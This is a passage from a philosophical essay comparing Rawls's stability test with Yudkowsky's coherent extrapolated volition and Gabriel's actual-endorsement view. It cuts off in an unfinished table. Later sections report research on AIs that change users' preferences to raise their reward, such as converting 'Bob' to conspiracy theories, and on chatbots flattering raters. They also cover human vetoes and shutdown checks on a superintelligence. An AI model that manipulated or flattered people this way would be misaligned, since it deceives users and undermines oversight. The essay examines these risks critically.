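Existing democracies provide evidence about whole lives, though not about lives under Rawls's principles. Klosko (2015), in *Rawls, Weithman, and the Stability of Liberal Democracy*, points out that Western democracies have faced almost no opposition outside the law since the Second World War, with Northern Ireland as the main exception. He thinks this is due to a mixture of willingness and coercion, citing taxes as an example. By one estimate, Americans voluntarily paid 83 percent of the taxes they owed in 2006. Estimates from a few years earlier were 78 percent for Britain, 68 percent for Germany and 62 percent for Italy.

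These figures do not show why people paid. Many employers deduct tax before their workers see the money, so the tax paid on Ruth's wages as a bus driver is little evidence of her conscience. Whether she declares the cash she earns at weddings is much better evidence, but tax collectors find that kind of income hardest to measure.

Klosko also asks how many people would complete the moral development that Rawls describes, and whether just institutions would influence them more than other forces, such as a consumer culture. Rawls gave no figures. Klosko complains that Rawls offered no evidence for the Aristotelian principle, the empirical claim that people enjoy using their more developed abilities.

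In earlier work, Klosko used opinion surveys to question whether people in liberal democracies share the convictions Rawls attributed to them. He argued that they agree much more about democratic procedures than about principles of justice, and that many are unwilling to extend basic liberties to groups they dislike.

A Rawlsian can reply that these people grew up in societies much less just than the one Rawls imagined, and that they were giving quick answers to an interviewer. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast in Part Three, but it helps *Political Liberalism* less, because there Rawls started from ideas he thought were already present in the public life of democracies. If many citizens reject those ideas when an unpopular group wants to hold a meeting, he cannot blame the result entirely on their upbringing. He may have been describing the views of judges and constitutional lawyers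 better than those of the public.

### East and West Germans

For forty-five years, East and West Germans lived under very different institutions. The Allies had set the border by bargaining and by where their armies stood in 1945, not by what Germans on each side wanted. Average incomes in the two parts had been almost identical before the war. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2006; final version 2007), the economists Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used this division to test whether institutions change what people want from the state.

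In 1997 and 2002, interviewers for a large German household survey asked who should be responsible for people's financial security when they were unemployed, ill, old, supporting a family or in need of care. In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say that it should be only or mostly the state. The gap was between 3 and 11 points for people born after 1975, but between 21 and 49 points for people born in 1930 or earlier, among whom the East Germans had lived longer under communism.

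Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that about a quarter of the gap between East and West Germans' support for the state arose because the East was poorer and received money from the rest of the country. People who disliked an all-providing state may also have gone west, since around three million left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. But migration alone would not explain why individual East Germans moved towards West German views between 1997 and 2002. The economists calculated that, at a steady pace, the gap would disappear between 20 and 40 years after reunification.

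Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, in *good bye lenin revisited*, added answers from 2017 and found that East Germans still wanted more from the state than West Germans did. On average, individual East Germans had stopped moving closer to West German views after 2002. Even people born after reunification tended to favour the state more if their parents came from the East, whether or not they lived there themselves.

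Rawls's forecast depends on institutions shaping what people want, but each of his psychological laws assumes that those institutions are just. East Germany had a secret police and no free elections, and it shot people who tried to leave. Its citizens still became attached to one of its central ideas, and some of them passed that attachment on to children who never lived under that government.

Perhaps East Germans were responding to something good. Rawls also wanted society to guarantee a minimum income, and they may have learned from experience that a state could protect people from poverty. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if some East German policies had worked better, West Germans should have preferred them too, unless they lacked the information. That exception matters because West Germans had never lived under those policies. We cannot tell from the survey whether East Germans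 had learned from their experience, absorbed what their teachers told them, or just got used to those policies.

The same problem applies to West Germans. Their schools, newspapers and employers had also influenced them for forty-five years. The economists used them as a control group to measure the effect of communism, but this does not make their opinions the right ones. If each system leads people to want what it provides, each will look better when its own people judge it, and we cannot tell from their support alone which system is more just.

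### A caste whose lowest members approve

Suppose a country has a caste of tanners who may not own land or attend the upper school. A tanner called Mina thinks this is right. The priests taught her as a child that every caste has its own duties, and she is proud of doing hers well. If asked in private, nine out of ten tanners would say they wanted no change.

Their approval is poor evidence because the priests' teaching would probably have produced it even if the castes were unfair. Suppose people taught this way approve of an arrangement 90% of the time when it treats them fairly and 80% of the time when it does not. Mina's approval then favours the view that the castes are fair, but only by nine to eight. If she objected despite the teaching, her objection would favour the opposite view by two to one. Asking more tanners may not help much, since they all had the same teachers.

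Many philosophers would agree that Mina's approval should count for less than Ruth's, but they need to explain why.

### Power that produces its own support

The British philosopher Bernard Williams proposed what he called the critical theory principle: people's acceptance of a justification for the power that coerces them does not count if they accept it only because that power made them. In Mina's country, the priests run the only schools that tanners may attend and can have a tanner beaten for questioning the rules, so Mina's approval of the rules does not count in their favour.

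But Ruth's society also has power over her. The law required her to go to school, and taxes paid the teachers who encouraged her to be just. Rawls's stability test can't rule out all support that institutions produce, because it is a test of whether people raised under just institutions would come to support them.

Williams knew that much depended on what "produced by" meant. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. This test helps to distinguish Mina from Ruth. If Mina discovered that the priests' grandfathers had invented the tanners' duties to keep them off the good land, she would probably be furious. Ruth could learn everything about how her parents, her team and her school had influenced her and find little to object to.

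The question is harder to answer if the priests hide nothing. They may tell Mina that they taught her the duties of her caste as a small child because people rarely accept them later. She may think this over and conclude that the priests did her a kindness. If her approval now counts, the caste system passes the stability test. If we say it still doesn't count because she ought to have objected, we are judging her answer by a standard of justice she does not share.

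### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed "adaptive preferences", which people form when, without noticing why, they stop wanting what they cannot have. The fox in the fable, for example, decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one has.

He thought a preference was less suspect if the person was free to do otherwise. The government could open the upper school to tanners and see how many enrol. If hundreds do, their earlier contentment was probably sour grapes. If Mina's daughter could easily become a teacher and still prefers working with leather, it is much harder to say that necessity made her prefer it.

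One advantage of this is that someone can try it without first deciding what justice requires. But the results may take a long time. East Germans gained the right to leave in November 1989 and a free press over the following months, yet many of their views changed slowly or not at all. A preference that survives new opportunities may be a considered opinion or an old habit. Also, once the school is open to the tanners, they are no longer judging the society that Mina approved of, because their exclusion from the school was part of what they had accepted.

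People also adapt to limits that are fair. A slaveholder's son who grows up after abolition might expect at ten to own people and have no wish to by thirty. Like Mina, he would have stopped wanting what he could not have, perhaps without noticing. Rawls expected citizens in general to fit their aims to the share they could fairly expect. We think the slaveholder's son has improved and Mina has lost something, but this is because we already think abolition was just and the closed school was not.

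### Full knowledge

Under Rawls's publicity condition, support counts only if it survives when everyone knows the principles and the real grounds for them. This rules out support that the priests win by teaching a false history. The condition is less effective if they claim only that tanners ought to serve the other castes, because no archival document could show that this is a lie.

Rawls later added that the general beliefs behind a public conception of justice should rest on common sense and on methods of inquiry that citizens share. The priests' appeal to revelation would not meet this requirement. They could answer that everyone in their country accepts revelation. Rawls would say that people who were free to question the revelation would eventually disagree about it, as they have wherever they were allowed to. He is probably right, but his answer relies on what people would think if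 they had freedom of speech and conscience, which the priests do not believe they should have.

### Teaching and indoctrination

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that citizens could not object to an upbringing that gave them a sense of justice, because when the parties agree on principles, they also agree to the moral education those principles need. He added that teachers would give children reasons as far as they could understand them, so nobody's convictions would come from coercive indoctrination.

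The argument from the parties' agreement assumes that the principles are right. The priests could argue in the same way that they may teach Mina her duties because the true order of society requires it. Rawls's remark about giving reasons is more useful, because it concerns how people teach as well as what they teach. A visitor with no opinion about how much doctors should earn could still find out whether teachers answer awkward questions, whether pupils can read what opponents have written, and whether someone who stops believing keeps her job. East Germany would have done badly on these checks, as would Mina's country.

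These checks are not neutral, because they amount to much of what Rawls's first principle protects. A priest who believes that doubt ruins souls has no reason to accept them. I can find no check among these proposals that would distinguish education from indoctrination for someone who rejects free inquiry altogether.

The checks on whose support counts assume some of Rawls's principles and not others. Suppose two countries protect free speech, but one adopts the difference principle while the other guarantees a minimum income and otherwise maximizes the average. After two generations, researchers could ask the doctors and the poorest workers in each country what they think of their own system. The researchers would not have used either economic rule to decide whose answers count, so the answers would be evidence of how well each rule wins support.

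Nobody could test free speech itself in quite this way, because people who have never had it cannot give answers that pass the checks. Their objections can still count for something, especially when objecting is dangerous. In the autumn of 1989, hundreds of thousands of East Germans marched for free elections after forty years of being taught that they did not need them. Their demand did not come from their government's teaching, though West German television, which most of them could watch, may have influenced it.

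## What extrapolated volition already checks

Rawls's parties choose principles and then forecast whether people raised under them would support them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed leaving a similar forecast to a machine. He argued that the builders of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should have it work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. He opposed giving it a list of moral principles instead, because the builders might get the list wrong and be unable to correct it later.

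### What Fred would want

Yudkowsky imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

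Harder questions involve changing Fred more. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together, and were closer to the people they would like to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He says he wants to because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. "Grown up farther together" means that the AI must also predict how people would influence one another, since nobody forms their opinions alone.

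The AI would act only where these improved wishes agree, or "cohere". A strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of people might offset a weak and confused one held by 60 percent, so this is not a simple majority vote.

Yudkowsky used three terms for how far an AI can rely on its prediction of what someone wants, such as whether the miller's daughter wants to give up her mill.

- "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to her as she is now. It is short if she would agree as soon as she heard that the mill was about to collapse. It is medium if she would need years of education and argument before the answer seemed obvious, and long if she could make no sense of it.
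- "Spread" is how unpredictable her wish is. There might be a 30 percent chance that she would come round to the common fund, depending on whom she married.
- "Muddle" is contradiction in what she wants. If she gave up the mill she would want it back, and if she kept it she would wish she had given it up.

Yudkowsky thought that all three should count more heavily against doing something than against preventing it. If our distant future selves would probably place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we could not understand, the AI should not start filling our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. When the predictions became too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

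He already doubted some of this when he published the paper. If every large change needed very broad agreement, people might never escape the programmers' first design. He therefore said the rules about how much agreement the AI needed might not be part of the design.

### Regret and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky complained that other people's plans for a moral AI had no way out if the programmers chose badly. He thought his own plan had one, because the AI would look ahead for things that people would come to regret. We now find it appalling that black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and our descendants may feel the same about our keeping chimpanzees in cages. Yudkowsky wrote that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now," so the AI should not wait for our descendants to object.

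The procedure could also replace itself. Yudkowsky called it an "initial dynamic", meant only to find out what people would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI, or nothing. It would shut down if people's improved selves did not want a machine to act on predictions about them. Yudkowsky also expected people to take over by voting directly once they were wise enough that their votes no longer conflicted badly with their volitions.

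All these provisions depend on the AI's predictions. If it is wrong about what people would want, it may also be wrong about what they would regret, or about whether they would want it to stop. Yudkowsky therefore considered a separate check, called a Last Judge. Before the AI took irreversible action, someone known for being tolerant and broad-minded would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it.

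The Last Judge could stop the AI but not change its plans. Yudkowsky thought the programmers could rightly refuse to go ahead, but that altering the outcome to suit themselves would amount to taking over the world. If the Judge said no, they could try another reasonable way of working out what humanity wants. He suggested a limit of three attempts, because people who try many designs can keep the one whose future they like. Choosing among three gives them about 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3), compared with 4 bits for sixteen.

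Yudkowsky was uneasy about giving a Last Judge even this limited veto. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified to learn that by 2000 the federal government had imposed racial equality on every state. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A Last Judge from 1800 could have prevented a better future. Yudkowsky expected any really good future to contain something that would horrify us too. He left open whether to have a Last Judge, but did not want anyone to start the AI until it was clearly better than its programmers at checking whether such a system worked.

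The example shows that horror at an unfamiliar society is weak evidence against it. But the reaction depends a lot on who is looking. A slave in 1800 might have disliked much about the year 2000 and still accepted it without hesitation. Yudkowsky describes the Judge without explaining how people in that position would be heard.

### The politician and the genie

Yudkowsky did not think people should treat one another as his AI would treat them. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should accept his answer. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. People are bad at predicting what others would want and too ready to interfere in their lives "for their own good", so they should act only on short-distance predictions, with exceptions such as parents looking after children.

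He thought a powerful machine was different. In his example, a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous. Fred angrily tells it to stop talking and obey, so it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between this and shooting Fred, because Fred's insistence does not excuse an AI that knows what will happen and can easily prevent it.

This is convincing when Fred has made a factual mistake that will kill him, but less so when he understands the AI's plan and thinks it wrong. Yudkowsky's reasons for distrusting the politician also apply to the AI until someone has shown that it predicts accurately and has no aims of its own. One can check a prediction about the diamond by opening the box, but checking a medium-distance prediction would take years of education and argument to see whether Fred came to agree. With a long-distance prediction, he may never agree.

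### Compared with Rawls's test

Rawls and Yudkowsky both rely on predicted endorsement, the support that a theorist or a machine expects people would give. They make different predictions about different people.

| | Rawls's stability test | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Whose support counts | Ordinary people raised under the principles | Improved versions of people now alive |
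| Who predicts it | The parties, using general facts of psychology | An AI, using models of people's minds |
| When | Before the society exists | Before the AI acts, allowing for later regret |
| Under what conditions | Just institutions, whose principles and grounds everyone knows | More knowledge, faster thought, a longer life together, and characters closer to those people wish they had |
| What a predicted refusal does | The parties reconsider their choice | The AI holds back, changes the rules or shuts down |

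Yudkowsky's proposal is closer to another part of Rawls's theory, reflective equilibrium. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital, which Yudkowsky helped write, lists reflective equilibrium among the idea's closest antecedents. An AI would predict where people would end up if they kept adjusting their principles and judgments for much longer, but that does not tell us how they would feel after growing up under the result.

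Suppose an AI had predicted what the founders of the town with the inheritance rule would want if they had thought about inheritance for another fifty years. They might still have voted for the rule if they had spent those years on the theory of fair shares. To avoid their mistake, they would also have had to ask what their children would become attached to. Wiser founders would probably have asked, and the extrapolation would then include a forecast like Rawls's, but Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require one. His provision on regret comes closest to requiring it, though the later selves he describes could be people who have lived under the AI's rules or people who have merely learned more.

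Rawls's test also avoids the difficulty about 1800. Rawls would ask about people who had lived under the institutions of 2000 since childhood, so the horror of Americans in 1800 would not count against those institutions.

Extrapolation works better for Mina, the tanner whose priests taught her to accept her caste. An AI could predict how she would react on learning that the priests' grandfathers had invented her duties, without first deciding whether castes are just. But the AI would also have to consider the person Mina wishes she were, and she may wish to be a more obedient tanner. Yudkowsky hoped that knowledge, further thought and the company of other people would correct such wishes, but they might not correct Mina's if the priests had told her no lies.

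The two proposals differ most over Rawls's publicity condition. Yudkowsky would have liked the AI's rules to be few and simple enough for everyone to learn, but he left this out of the initial design because it was only a guess about what people would want. He also guessed that people would be worse off if the AI argued with them or even showed its reasoning. They might ask the AI for answers instead of working out their own philosophies, and it would then have nothing to extrapolate except their habit of asking. This fear is reasonable, but people cannot support a rule in the way Rawls meant unless they can see the reasons for it.

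An objection from someone living under the AI would also have no formal role. When a reader asked what would happen if people disagreed with it, Yudkowsky suggested that silence might be an appropriate response. He added that the AI would have no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to adopt its conclusions. But his disagreement could not stop the AI unless it changed the AI's prediction. The miller's daughter had more power, because the inheritance rule failed once enough people refused to follow it.

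### Later versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014) and took the idea of a human check further. Before starting the AI, its builders could ask a separate AI, which only answered questions, what would probably happen. It might produce pictures of the future, figures on how well people were living, and biographies of a few of them. Bostrom thought it would be prudent to look, but that the reviewer should be able to reject the result only a few times, after which the builders would abandon the whole project.

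Bostrom also thought that people's improved wishes might not be good. He considered limiting the AI to morally permissible actions, even if humanity would want otherwise. This would protect a minority from a cruel majority if the AI judged morality correctly. But he warned that a very demanding morality might require the AI to sacrifice all of us for some greater good.

He also saw a drawback to previewing the outcome. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist might both accept Yudkowsky's procedure, because each believes everyone would agree with him after enough thought. If they could see the verdict, at least one would be disappointed. Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it, and grants that agreement is easier before the answer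 is known. This falls well short of an overlapping consensus like Hannah and Daniel's support for equal liberty of conscience, which they give knowing exactly what it is. The Taliban member and the humanist each support the procedure expecting its verdict to match their own views.

The Arbital article isolates the Last Judge further, because programmers who could see why the Judge had said no might be tempted to adjust the AI until it gave them the future they wanted. The article suggests putting a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that only the refusal gets out.

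It also adds a new check, in case most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. Suppose that 90 percent of humanity, with all their improvements, would happily keep artificial people as slaves. The AI would then proceed as follows:

1. It predicts what everyone now alive would want.
2. It predicts whether the people who contributed to building it would, in their improved form, find this too horrible to allow. If they would not, it goes ahead.
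3. If they would, it repeats the first prediction but leaves out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power.
4. It puts the new result to the contributors' improved selves, and if they would reject this too, it shuts down.

The third step resembles Rawls's decision to count only the support of reasonable citizens, although it applies only after the first result has failed. The second step is harder to reconcile with the 2004 paper, where Yudkowsky said that programmers did not deserve a larger say than anyone else. They could already switch the AI off, but the second step would also let their predicted judgment block what the rest of humanity would want. Because the judgment is predicted, the contributors themselves would not have to approve of anything.

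The article proposes extrapolating only people who are alive when the AI starts. It leaves out the dead, animals and future generations, on the grounds that the living can decide to care about them and that "everyone now alive" is a simple group to agree on. Rawls's test is about the support of people raised under the chosen principles, and children born later would be the first to grow up entirely under the AI's arrangements. These children would therefore count only as far as the improved versions of their elders cared about them.

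Yudkowsky no longer seems to think that anyone should try extrapolated volition soon. The Arbital article already advised against it for a first advanced AI, which should do some limited task instead, and he was more pessimistic in a note he added in 2023. The article had suggested that improved selves might bargain as if in a parliament, so that a minority who cared intensely about animals could use its influence to protect them. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this can go badly wrong if the bargaining starts from the assumption that, without a deal, one person chosen at random will rule everyone.

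Suppose one person in a hundred sincerely wants everybody else to suffer, and that such a future would be 100 times as bad for the others as a good future would be good. Without a deal, the others have a 99 percent chance of a good future, worth 1, and a 1 percent chance of the bad one, worth −100, for an average of −0.01. They would do slightly better to accept a deal worth 0, in which the cruel minority gets everything but tortures nobody. Rawls would not let that minority bargain, because terms extorted by threats are not fair. Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg's objection, and added that trying to carry out the proposal was probably a bad idea for people of ordinary human intelligence, even if they had a long time to think about it.

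Yudkowsky's recent work is mainly about whether to build such machines at all. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, explains that he and his co-author Nate Soares expect people to lose control of a superhuman AI by default. An AI outside human control would have no reason to carry out anyone's wishes, improved or not. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2004, when he warned that without a technical solution, what the designers wanted would make no difference.

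## Whether extrapolated AI values should have to win actual endorsement

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would act on what it predicted people would endorse, and their real objections could stop it only by changing that prediction. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, wanted actual endorsement, meaning the support of people who have lived with the principles and could refuse them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that a developer who built the true morality into a powerful AI would still be imposing it on people who reasonably disagreed. He therefore looked for principles that people could each support for their own reasons, as in Rawls's overlapping consensus.

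A review of 84 ethics codes for AI had found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. Gabriel doubted that this was a consensus, because people who all favour "fairness" may mean different things by it, and companies had written the largest share of the codes. He said that principles for AI must include the views of many cultures and give concrete guidance. They must also be stable, so that people go on endorsing them "once they have seen them implemented in practice". He took the stability condition from Rawls's 1987 article on overlapping consensus.

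Gabriel's condition is more demanding than Rawls's forecast in Part Three. Rawls's parties only have to predict that people would support the principles, while Gabriel requires people to actually support them after seeing them at work. His condition is less demanding in one respect, because Rawls's citizens have lived under their principles since childhood, while Gabriel's might have known theirs for a year. He also offered the condition as a sign that a consensus exists, not as a rule that developers must withdraw an AI if people reject its principles.

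Gabriel's later work is mostly about how to choose principles fairly. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that being helpful, honest and harmless is not enough for an AI, because someone must justify its operation to the people it affects. It proposes aligning AI with whatever principles fair processes produce. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that people should actively endorse the results. In *Who should make the rules that govern AI?*, published in Nautilus, Gabriel and his colleague Laura Weidinger say that everyone affected should have a say, and that someone will have to keep asking them because their views change.

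Choosing principles fairly may make people more likely to support them later, as the experiments by Weidinger and colleagues suggest, but it does not guarantee that support. The town's founders chose their inheritance rule behind a veil of ignorance, but the miller's daughter still would not give up the mill.

### Why a prediction may not be enough

Suppose an AI that acts on extrapolated volition concludes that every child between six and twelve should have their own AI tutor instead of classroom lessons. It predicts that people would want this if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Ruth, who has a six-year-old daughter, does not want it.

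The prediction may be wrong. It is partly about what Ruth would think if she had studied education for fifty years, and nobody can ask that version of her. The AI might also be right about which principles people would accept but wrong about how they would apply them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compared people's choices between AI answers with the choices that a set of written principles recommended. The principles often conflicted or gave no guidance, and even when they agreed, people often chose differently. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) concludes that general principles do not determine what to do in particular cases. Ruth could sincerely agree that every child should learn at her own pace and still be dismayed to see her daughter alone with a screen at nine in the morning.

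A defender of extrapolation could reply that a good enough AI would also predict Ruth's dismay, and might predict her future opinions better than she can. This may be true, but people can confirm it only by checking the AI's predictions against what happens. If it correctly predicts what parents will think after a month with the tutors, people have some reason to trust its predictions for a year, but much less reason to trust its predictions of what parents would think after fifty years of study.

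The improved person may also differ greatly from the real one. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that Hannah would lose her faith if she learned enough history and thought about it for a century. The improved Hannah wants tutors who never mention God, but the living Hannah has no obvious reason to accept this as her own wish. The AI could instead work out what the improved Hannah would want for Hannah as she is now, much as a chess master suggests moves that a beginner can follow up. That helps if the improved Hannah respects the faith she has lost. If she thinks that faith is harmful, she will still overrule the living Hannah, who has only the AI's word that her improved self would want this.

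Ruth might also object to a perfect prediction. Even if her husband knows exactly how she will vote, he isn't allowed to fill in her ballot. In a 2022 essay, Gabriel argued that AI that helps run a society's main institutions must meet a standard of public justification, as those institutions must in Rawls's theory.

People can be owed a justification for a decision without having the right to veto it. *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse* discusses IMPACT, a system that a school district used in deciding which teachers to fire, and argues that firing a teacher wrongs her if it relies on a system she could not reasonably endorse. This standard is hypothetical, since a teacher could reasonably endorse a fair system and still reject it because she lost her job. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes holding AI accountable the way public health officials are. Elected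 bodies oversee these officials, who give reasons that people can contest. Most of us accept their decisions without voting on each one.

Ruth's claim to a say therefore requires some way for people to stop the AI, especially when its plans would change how a whole generation grows up, but not everyone's consent to everything it does.

### Shock, prejudice and second chances

Yudkowsky worried that a Last Judge might reject a good future because it was unfamiliar. Voters could reject AI tutors for the same reason if the government held a vote tomorrow. But this is an objection to asking people too early, and Gabriel would ask them after they had seen the principles in practice.

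In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city centre, although most residents were against it. The charge ended in July, as planned. In September, after seeing the emptier streets, a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring it back. Several neighbouring municipalities, whose residents paid the charge when they drove in, voted against it. The trial seems to have overcome some of the hostility, but the result still depended on who could vote. The trial also lasted only seven months, whereas some of Ruth's fears about the tutors could not come true until her daughter had grown up.

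Prejudice is a more serious problem because it can survive a trial. Neuman points out in *Justice After Identity* (2026) that popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just, and that people's preferences may have adapted to oppression. Suppose an AI in Mina's country correctly predicts that everyone would abolish the castes after enough thought. If the AI must first win the approval of the people living there now, the tanners may have to wait another century for the right to own land.

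The requirement limits only what the AI may do on its own authority. Reformers can still campaign against the castes, and the AI can publish its arguments for them to use. Whoever runs the test can also count the tanners' answers separately, so that the landowning castes cannot outvote them. Separate counting won't always help, since Mina herself approves of her caste. The AI also can't ignore unreasonable refusals, as Rawls did, because it would then be deciding whose objections to its own plans were reasonable. A society that insists on actual endorsement will sometimes keep an injustice longer than it needed to, and the victims will suffer most from the delay.

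The builders of an AI may also have only one chance to set its values. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI able to do every task as well as a person could preserve detailed values without error and keep institutions pursuing them for millions of years. Builders who can choose only once cannot try the values out on the public first. This gives them more reason to fear a bad forecast, so they should look for a way to keep the choice open before trusting even the best forecast available. Forethought notes that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. Those people could then change its values if they turned out badly.

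### An AI that changes the people it asks

The tutors would talk to Ruth's daughter for hours every day from the age of six. If she grows up to approve of AI tutors, that may be because they taught her to.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem mathematically. In the usual model, a fixed function scores what an AI does, and training leads the AI to seek a high total score. In the paper's model, the scores depend on a person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

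In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes this at first and scores it at −100. It turns him into a believer, however, and he then scores every further conspiracy theory at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories n times, the total is

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2),

which is positive from the third time on. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, and he will be glad that it did. The outcome changes if other versions of Bob supply the scores.

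| Whose scores count | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The AI converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead. |
| Bob's at the end | The AI converts him at once, because his earlier objection no longer counts. |
| Bob's at the start | The AI leaves him alone. But if he starts as a believer, it keeps him one, and wins him back if he begins to doubt. |
| Those Bob would have given without the AI | The AI leaves him alone, but it also gives up on helping people to better opinions than they would have reached anyway. |
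| An ideal Bob's | Someone first has to decide which Bob is ideal. |

Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in the last group. Its advantage here is that the AI gains nothing by converting the living Bob if his scores don't count. But the AI may still change him for the worse while serving his ideal self. In another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that treats this ambition as the one that counts will push him into the life of a poet and keep him there after he comes to hate it.

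Carroll and colleagues also consider letting every version of a person object. An AI's plan π is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ.

Here θ is any state of mind the person could come to have, and EU_θ is the total score the person would expect to give in that state. Bob could never complain about an AI that kept to this rule, but in his case only doing nothing passes. The AI tutors would also fail, since some possible version of Ruth would always hate them. An endorsement test has to overrule some people's objections.

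The scores alone do not show whether an influence is good. A man who dreads learning to swim and then comes to love it could give the same scores as Bob. We approve of the swimming lessons because of what we think about swimming and about how his teacher persuaded him, and neither appears in the scores. Carroll and colleagues accept that the scores may not identify the right standard. They tested eight ways of choosing whose scores count, and each either rewarded bad influence or made the AI too cautious to be useful.

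Ordinary chatbots already raise a version of this problem. Developers often train them on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery or hiding information as well as good answers. Carroll and colleagues cite documented cases of chatbots telling people what they want to hear, and add that commercial pressure makes such influence more likely. A government that judged AI tutors only by their pupils' approval would give the tutors the same incentive.

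### Approval for the right reasons

Rawls wanted just institutions to be stable for the right reasons, which excludes support that rests on force or deception. Williams's critical theory principle would also exclude approval that people give only because of the tutors' power over them. But all education influences children, so influence alone cannot count against the tutors.

Under Rawls's publicity condition, the government should at least disclose what the tutors are meant to teach, why, and how it expects them to change children's opinions. Disclosure is not enough, because Bob could know exactly how the AI converted him and still be grateful.

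Ruth's daughter would also need information from sources independent of the tutors. Another chatbot from the same company would be of limited use. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises a similar concern about how the expected loyalty of Claude, Anthropic's AI, to the company would affect what it tells researchers critical of Anthropic or users comparing it with competitors. A tutor may likewise be a poor guide to whether children should have tutors. The girl would do better to hear from teachers, older pupils and people who had left the scheme.

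She and her parents must also be free to refuse. If universities admitted only children who had used the tutors, few families would leave, whatever they thought. Families also need somewhere to go, so the district has to keep ordinary schools open.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from one that comes from pressure or manipulation. This is the right distinction, but judging what someone would endorse still requires a prediction. Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by giving people a real opportunity to reflect. For example, former pupils could spend a year at an ordinary school, away from the tutors, before anyone asks for their opinion.

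### When three groups disagree

Suppose 70 percent of people's extrapolated selves approve of replacing classroom lessons with AI tutors, but only 40 percent of living people do. Among people later raised under the change, 80 percent approve.

When the government first decides, it can measure only the 40 percent figure. The 70 percent figure is a prediction, and so is the 80 percent figure until children have grown up with the tutors. If the same AI made both predictions, one mistake about people could have raised both figures.

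The AI's prediction that 70 percent of people would approve if they were wiser is a reason to investigate further. Only 40 percent approve now, so at least 30 in every hundred people do not approve but, according to the AI, would if they were wiser. That number could be as high as 60 if the AI also expects 30 of the 40 who approve now to change their minds. The government could choose a thousand people at random and pay them to study the evidence for six months, with advocates on both sides. If 60 percent of them then approved, the AI's prediction would look more credible. If only 40 percent did, the prediction might be wrong, or six months of explanation might not be enough to bring people to the views their wiser selves would hold. In either case, Ruth would have little reason to defer to the prediction.

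With only 40 percent support, the public has not chosen the tutors, so the government cannot impose them everywhere and claim to be carrying out people's wishes. That does not show that tutors are bad for children, since some of the other 60 percent may just dislike the idea of a machine in the nursery. Ruth has a better objection, which the AI may have overlooked. She learned to be fair partly by playing football with other girls, as Rawls's account of moral learning would predict, and she is afraid that children taught alone will not learn fairness.

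The 80 percent comes closest to what Rawls wanted to know, because it is about people raised under the arrangement. But if 80 percent of people who had human teachers also approve of how they learned, people may simply like what they are used to. The tutors may also influence whether pupils approve. Suppose half of the pupils hear about schooling mainly from their tutors and the other half from independent sources. If 95 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second approve, the average is still 80, but much of the approval probably comes from what the tutors say about themselves. If 80 percent approve in both groups, the result is much better evidence for the tutors.

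These figures would justify trying the tutors in a few districts. They would not justify closing the schools.

### A trial that people can end

The trial could work as follows, under a public body that neither the AI nor its developer controls.

| | Terms of the trial |
|---|---|
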